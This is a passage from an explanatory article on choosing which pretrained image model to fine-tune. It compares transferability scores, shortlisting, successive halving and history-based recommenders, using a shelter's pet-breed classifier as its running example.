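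There is no obvious reason why a smaller margin should be better, and the researchers say they set these preferences empirically. They did so without using the four tasks in the table, which makes the result more credible. But four tasks are few, and the labels for two of them, both concerning coronary arteries, are provisional. In one of these two, the researchers treated 44 scans without expert outlines as having nothing to outline. They also used a simplified version of CC-FV, so the original might do better.

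Applying all three statistics to every pair and taking a majority vote raised the Kendall correlation from 0.433 to 0.480, but it also raised the shortlist regret from 0.16 to 1.23 Dice points. Comparing the methods by correlation alone would therefore make the majority vote look better, despite its higher regret.

Across all nine segmentation tasks, InsightRank's shortlist included the best model four times, and the best model on the shortlist scored an average of 0.24 points below the best candidate. On seven of these tasks, fine-tuning all 23 candidates took 1,820 hours of computing. Extracting features from all 23 and fine-tuning three took 258 hours, not counting the time to calculate the statistics.

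The rankings were less accurate for the five tasks with one answer per scan. LogME's average Kendall correlation was 0.05 using the last layer and 0.11 averaged over four layers. InsightRank, which used different statistics for these tasks, reached 0.35, but the researchers had developed it using all five. Even so, its three-model shortlist left out the best model for every task.

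## Deciding whether to reuse a model, and which one

None of the scores in the last section picked the best model reliably. They don't have to if the volunteer fine-tunes several candidates and keeps the most accurate, because a score then only needs to get one good model onto the shortlist. The evidence supports the following procedure, although no study seems to have tested it as a whole:

1. Write down the accuracy the shelter needs and the GPU-hours it can spend.
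2. Rank the candidates by a simple rule, such as size or accuracy on ImageNet.
3. Score them on the target photographs, preferably with a linear head or nearest neighbours.
4. Shortlist the top model from the simple ranking and the top few by score.
5. Fine-tune the shortlisted models for a few epochs, stop the worst ones and continue with the rest.
6. Measure the survivor's accuracy on photographs that played no part in the choice. Compare it with the shelter's requirement and, if there is reason to, with a model trained from scratch.

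The last step needs fresh photographs because the best of several results tends to overstate a model's accuracy through luck. Suppose four models are equally good and the volunteer tests each on 736 photographs, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the four results would be about one standard error too high on average. The real bias is smaller because all four models are tested on the same photographs, which makes their errors correlated.

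### What a shortlist costs

With eleven candidates at 10 GPU-hours each, fine-tuning all of them takes 110 hours. If scoring all eleven takes one hour and the volunteer then fine-tunes three, the total is 31. In general, with $S$ hours for scoring, $k$ models on the shortlist and $f$ hours to fine-tune each:

$$\text{cost} = S + kf$$

The 79 hours are saved by fine-tuning fewer models, not by the score. Three models drawn at random would take 30 hours to fine-tune and would include the best one 27% of the time. As with the three-dimensional scans, the score is worth the extra hour it takes only if its shortlist has lower regret than three random models or the top three of a fixed order.

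The volunteer can choose the length of the shortlist by comparing the extra hours with the regret they remove. If someone has fine-tuned every candidate on a few earlier tasks, she can estimate the regret from those results. With invented regrets, the choice might look like this:

| Models fine-tuned | GPU-hours | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 31 | 0.6 points |
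| 5 | 51 | 0.3 points |
| 11, without scoring | 110 | 0 |

Going from one model to three takes 20 more hours and raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The next 20 hours add only 0.3 points, and the last 0.3 points take 59 hours. For a shelter that takes in 2,000 animals a year, 0.3 points means identifying the breed of six more animals correctly.

Both the saving and the regret can be much larger than this. On image tasks, *SHiFT* reports maximum search speedups of 22.6 to 45.0 times over fine-tuning every model. It also reports that a poor choice could lower accuracy by up to 43%.

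### When to skip the scoring

The volunteer has only four candidates, and fine-tuning each for 26 epochs would use about 30 watt-hours. She should skip the scoring and fine-tune all four.

Even a thorough search uses little energy on a small dataset. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks from 12 sources on each of eight medical datasets, with 50 trials of learning rate and weight decay for each source. The search used 0.42 kWh for 546 breast ultrasound images, 2.61 kWh for 4,708 chest X-rays and 65.68 kWh for 97,477 retinal scans. At the chest X-ray rate, the same search on the shelter's 3,680 photographs would use about 2 kWh. Scoring models is more useful for a dataset as large as the retinal scans, or when there are dozens of large networks to choose from.

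A score also helps little when the candidates would perform almost equally well. On images of blood cells, all 12 sources in the same study reached an AUC between 0.997 and 0.999, so any of them would have been a fine choice. Singh and colleagues point out that differences between fine-tuning runs alone can produce a gap of 0.2% between two leading models.

The volunteer can measure this variation by fine-tuning one model three times with different random seeds. If the results are 90.7%, 91.0% and 91.6%, there is little point in computing a score that might separate models half a point apart. The choice of test photographs adds more noise. If exactly one of two models is right on 6% of the 3,669 Pets test photographs, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

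### A general favourite and a task-specific one

The mixed shortlist in step 4 comes from *Which Model to Transfer? Finding the Needle in the Growing Haystack* (Renggli and colleagues, 2020), which compared ways of choosing among 46 models. Fifteen were ImageNet classifiers of different designs. Sixteen were ResNet-50s trained on a huge image collection or on parts of it, such as plants or mammals. The other fifteen were trained by various methods, some without labels. The 19 target tasks had 1,000 labelled images each and ranged from identifying pet breeds to counting objects in artificial scenes. The researchers fine-tuned 8,740 models to find the best one for each task.

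*Relative regret* is the accuracy gap between the best model and the chosen one, divided by the chosen model's error rate. If the best model reaches 90% accuracy and the chosen one 88%, the relative regret is 2/12, or 17%, so the best model would have made a sixth fewer errors.

Always picking the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy worked well among the 15 ImageNet classifiers. It found the best one on 12 of the 19 tasks, and the two models with the highest ImageNet accuracy included the best one on 17. A linear head did badly in this group. But when the researchers limited the candidates to networks no larger than a ResNet-50, many of them specialists, this fixed choice had a relative regret above 25% on about 30% of the tasks.

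The table shows how many of the 46 models someone would have to fine-tune to reach the best one, working down each ranking:

| Task | Ranked by linear head | Ranked by average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 1 | 13 |
| Flowers | 1 | 26 |
| House numbers | 23 | 1 |
| Aerial photographs | 35 | 1 |
| Viewing angle of a toy | 45 | 1 |

(The second ranking uses each model's fine-tuned accuracy averaged over all 19 tasks, so nobody could know it in advance.)

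Combining the two rankings helps because they fail on different tasks. The linear head's top two models include the best one on eight of the 19 tasks, and the top two by average accuracy include it on seven. Taking the top model from each ranking instead finds the best one on 12 tasks.

Renggli and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model with the best general record, which they measured by ImageNet accuracy, and choosing the rest of the shortlist by linear accuracy. When they shortlisted two models from all 46 candidates, this clearly beat choosing both by linear accuracy. The method needs no data from past fine-tuning runs. On Pets, the linear head ranked the best of the 46 models first, which is encouraging for anyone with photographs like the shelter's.

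Which simple rule to use in step 2 should depend on the candidate models. *SHiFT* advises that choosing by accuracy on the source dataset is often nearly optimal when all the models were trained on the same one. A fixed ranking by size worked very well for the eleven ImageNet networks that Singh and colleagues studied. But in the far more varied collection used in *ModelLens*, ranking by size had a weighted Kendall correlation of only 0.06 with the models' results on new datasets.

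### Stopping the losers early

The usual way to shorten the trials in step 5 is *successive halving*, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Its simplest form trains every candidate for a short time, keeps the better half, doubles the training time and repeats until one candidate is left.

With four models on the shortlist and 10 GPU-hours for a full run, the volunteer could train each one for a quarter of a run, using 10 GPU-hours in total. Training the best two to the halfway point would take another 5, and finishing the better one would take 5 more. Scoring adds 1 hour, for a total of 21, compared with 31 for fine-tuning three models in full.

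She may stop a model that starts slowly but would have turned out best. In the earlier example with cutoffs of 80% and 90%, a cut after three epochs would have removed model B, even though B reached 90% in half as many epochs as A.

Renggli and colleagues tried trials of only ten steps, about five epochs of their small datasets, and found them no better than a linear head for choosing models. They think the main cause was the learning rate, because some models needed a small one to avoid overshooting and others needed a large one to improve noticeably in ten steps. This should matter less in longer trials. The volunteer can also keep any model that falls below the cutoff by no more than the run-to-run variation in accuracy.

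Past learning curves make an early result easier to interpret. In *A Two-Phase Recall-and-Select Framework for Fast Model Selection*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tune every model on a set of benchmark datasets and store the curves. For each model, they group the datasets on which training went similarly. In an invented example, if a model had about 70% accuracy after one epoch on three past datasets and ended near 88% on all of them, then 70% after one epoch on a new dataset suggests a final accuracy near 88%. These predictions let them stop training more than half of the models at once.

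One method shortlists models by multiplying each model's average benchmark accuracy by its LEEP score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model with an average accuracy of 0.80 and a rescaled LEEP of 0.9 scores 0.72, so it ranks above a model with 0.90 and 0.7, which scores 0.63. To save time, the method groups models with similar benchmark results and computes LEEP for only one model in each group. It was about three times as fast as successive halving on all the models and five times as fast as fine-tuning them all. It does need a table of past runs, which takes a lot of computation to build but only has to be built once.

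Pineda Arango, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Quick-Tune*, choose the training settings along with the model. Every combination of model and settings is a candidate, and after each epoch the program decides which candidate to train next. One predictor estimates the candidate's error after another epoch from its learning curve so far, its settings and simple facts about the dataset. Another estimates how long that epoch will take. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of

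$$\frac{\text{expected improvement on the lowest error so far}}{\text{extra training time}}$$

Ranked by expected improvement per minute, a candidate with 0.4 points in two minutes (0.2 per minute) comes before one with 0.9 points in nine minutes (0.1 per minute).

The predictors learned from more than 20,000 past combinations of 24 models and their settings on over 80 datasets, which took 32 months of GPU time. On new datasets, Pineda Arango and colleagues compared the method with three single models at default settings. They give the regret on a scale where 0 is the best known result:

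| Method | Small datasets, 1 hour | Medium, 4 hours | Large, 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | 0.229 | 0.281 | 0.225 |
| Medium-sized model | 0.223 | 0.290 | 0.199 |
| Smallest model | 0.261 | 0.325 | 0.219 |
| Quick-Tune | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.052 |

Because the single models kept their default settings, the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing a better model. Quick-Tune also did better than choosing a model by LogME, LEEP or NCE and then tuning it, which suggests that choosing the model and settings together helps.

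A single large model was harder for Quick-Tune to beat. In a separate comparison on the small datasets, retraining only the head of a DINOv2 model with a billion weights gave a regret of 0.081, and Quick-Tune gave 0.072, a gap smaller than the variation in either result. With a longer time budget, the gap widened, with a regret of 0.018 for Quick-Tune and 0.067 for DINOv2. Someone without a history of past runs could reasonably start with one large general model, if it isn't too slow for everyday use.

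### Learning from finished runs

Other methods use past results to rank models before any trial. Li, Fowlkes and colleagues, in *Guided Recommendation for Model Fine-Tuning*, use a *factorisation machine*, a kind of model common in online recommendations. They describe a dataset by its number of images, its number of classes and a difficulty score from one reference network. They describe a model by its design family, input size, number of weights, computation and pretraining data. The predicted accuracy is

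$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle u_i, u_j\rangle\, z_i z_j$$

The numbers $z_i$ describe the dataset and the model, and $w_i$ is the separate effect of each number. The products $\langle u_i, u_j\rangle$ represent the effects of pairs of these numbers, such as large models gaining more on large datasets.

The history consists of 22 models fine-tuned on 40 tasks, plus the ImageNet accuracies of 409 models. To test the method on a task, the researchers left that task's results out of the history. These are the average Pearson correlations with fine-tuned accuracy across the 22 models:

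| Method | 19 specialised tasks | 6 DomainNet styles | 15 varied tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFC | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| PARC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Learned from ImageNet results only | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Learned from all results | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Learned from all results, with LFC | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

History and scores each improve predictions on the specialised tasks. On DomainNet, ImageNet results alone predict nearly as well as the full history, probably because the same strong models perform best on most of its image styles. On the varied tasks, which include medical scans and artificial scenes, even the best method's predictions correlate fairly weakly with the actual results.

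*ModelLens* uses 1.62 million public leaderboard records covering 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. It adds a general score, based on a model's size and family, to a specific score, based on the task, the metric, and the names and text descriptions of the model and dataset. During training, it randomly hides the identities of models and datasets so that the program will learn to use the descriptions and can rank new entries.

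For 609 new datasets, the weighted Kendall correlation was 0.745, and the method's first choice was the best model 27% of the time. For 375 new models, the correlation fell to 0.402, so the method is less reliable for recent releases.

Using text descriptions alone, *ModelLens* achieved an average correlation of 0.369 on eight image datasets, compared with 0.229 for LogME. Adding features computed from the target images raised it to 0.609. On Pets, descriptions alone (0.511) did worse than LogME (0.628) and N-LEEP (0.787), so the photographs contain information that a text description lacks. The leaderboards mix fine-tuned models with models used as they are, and *ModelLens* predicts only a ranking, not training time or accuracy values.

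The methods differ greatly in the history they need:

| Method | Past results | Information about the new task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renggli and colleagues | None, only published ImageNet accuracies | Labelled images |
| Two-phase selection | Learning curves of every model on benchmark datasets | Labelled images and short trials |
| Quick-Tune | Learning curves and running times for many settings | Labelled images and short trials |
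| Guided recommendation | Final accuracies on many tasks | Image and class counts, and a reference score |
| ModelLens | Public leaderboards | A text description, with images optional |

### Comparing the survivor with training from scratch

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, training from scratch took about 17 times as many steps as fine-tuning. At that ratio, training from scratch in the eleven-model example would take 170 GPU-hours, more than fine-tuning every candidate. The volunteer can skip it if the remaining candidate meets the shelter's requirement. If it doesn't, a model trained from scratch on 3,680 photographs is unlikely to do better, and the money is probably better spent on labelling more photographs.

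Comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch makes more sense when the dataset is large or the images are unusual. On three sets of abdominal scans, with 13,000 to 35,000 training images, Claßen and colleagues found that publicly available ResNet-18s trained only on the target data did better than all the ones they fine-tuned, though the differences were small and the training methods varied. Li, Fowlkes and colleagues add that, with enough data, a large network starting from random weights can beat a small pretrained one.

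LFC, LogME and PARC can't identify such cases. When Li, Fowlkes and colleagues applied them to networks with random weights, the scores had correlations of between 0.03 and 0.08 with the accuracy those designs reach on ImageNet. Only a training run with its own learning rate and enough time to converge can identify these cases.

### Calibrating an epoch estimate

A shelter with one project doesn't need a forecast in epochs, since it can simply fine-tune. An organisation that adapts models every month might. Predicting steps from gradients needs no past runs, but it forecasts training loss, not test accuracy. The known weaknesses of similarity scores suggest calibrating them locally. This is a recommendation drawn from that evidence, not an established method:

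1. Fix the network design, the training recipe, the batch size and the accuracy to reach.
2. Fine-tune a few source-target pairs that resemble future ones, and record both the score and the epochs to target.
3. Fit the logarithm of the number of epochs to the score, because the number often rises faster at high scores.
4. Leave out each pair in turn, predict it from the others, and compare the errors with those from guessing the average.
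5. Report a range based on the largest error, along with any runs that never reached the target.

The four invented RESQUE runs from earlier show the effect of the third step:

| Source | Actual epochs | Straight-line forecast | Logarithmic forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | −7 | 28 |
| B | 50 | 67 | 59 |
| C | 80 | 106 | 91 |
| D | 150 | 97 | 108 |

The average error falls from 36 epochs to 18, whereas guessing the average number of epochs gives an average error of 47. The worst logarithmic forecast is off by a factor of about 1.4, so a new forecast of 60 epochs would have a range of roughly 43 to 84.

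Four pairs are too few to rely on this range. If a fifth pair is like the others, its error still has about a one in five chance of being larger than the other four errors. With 19 pairs, the chance falls to about one in twenty. If the organisation expects new target datasets, it should leave out all the runs for one target at a time when measuring these errors, because runs on the same target share its difficulty.

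### Warning signs

A score that works well on older types of network can be less reliable on a new one. Li, Fowlkes and colleagues found that vision transformers were outliers in the LFC, LogME and PARC scores of 409 ImageNet models. Normalising the features reduced the problem and raised PARC's correlation with accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81.

There is also reason to doubt a transferability score when the target images are unlike the source data. In the same study, LFC had a correlation of about 0.8 on dogs, which resemble ImageNet, and 0.1 on aircraft. However, *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* found that LogME ranked models well on surgical video. Its Kendall correlation on one dataset ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, depending on how the researchers combined scores from different parts of the data.

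When few images are labeled, the ranking may depend on which ones. Claßen and colleagues drew five random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images each. LogME ranked the model pretrained on blood cells first for four samples and last for the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last every time. The same model's true rank, by AUC after fine-tuning, was third, sixth or tenth, depending on the training images. The volunteer can check for this instability by scoring the models on several random halves of her photographs. If the top model keeps changing, she should lengthen the shortlist.

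The measure of success can also change the ranking. On the full ultrasound dataset, the model pretrained on images of colon tissue tied for second place by accuracy but came eleventh of 12 by AUC. If the shelter cares most about rare breeds, it should judge the trials by accuracy averaged over breeds, even if the score was designed to predict a different measure.

An epoch forecast is least reliable when the required accuracy is close to the best the model can reach. Suppose accuracy starts at 52% and the gap to the model's ceiling shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every five epochs. This is how long it takes to reach 90%:

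| Highest accuracy the model can reach | Epochs to 90% |
| --- | --- |
| 92% | 15 |
| 91% | 18 |
| 90.2% | 26 |
| 89.9% | never |

An error of about two points in the predicted ceiling can mean that a job expected to take 15 epochs never reaches its target accuracy. Before she starts, the volunteer should therefore set a maximum number of epochs and decide whether 89% accuracy would be enough.
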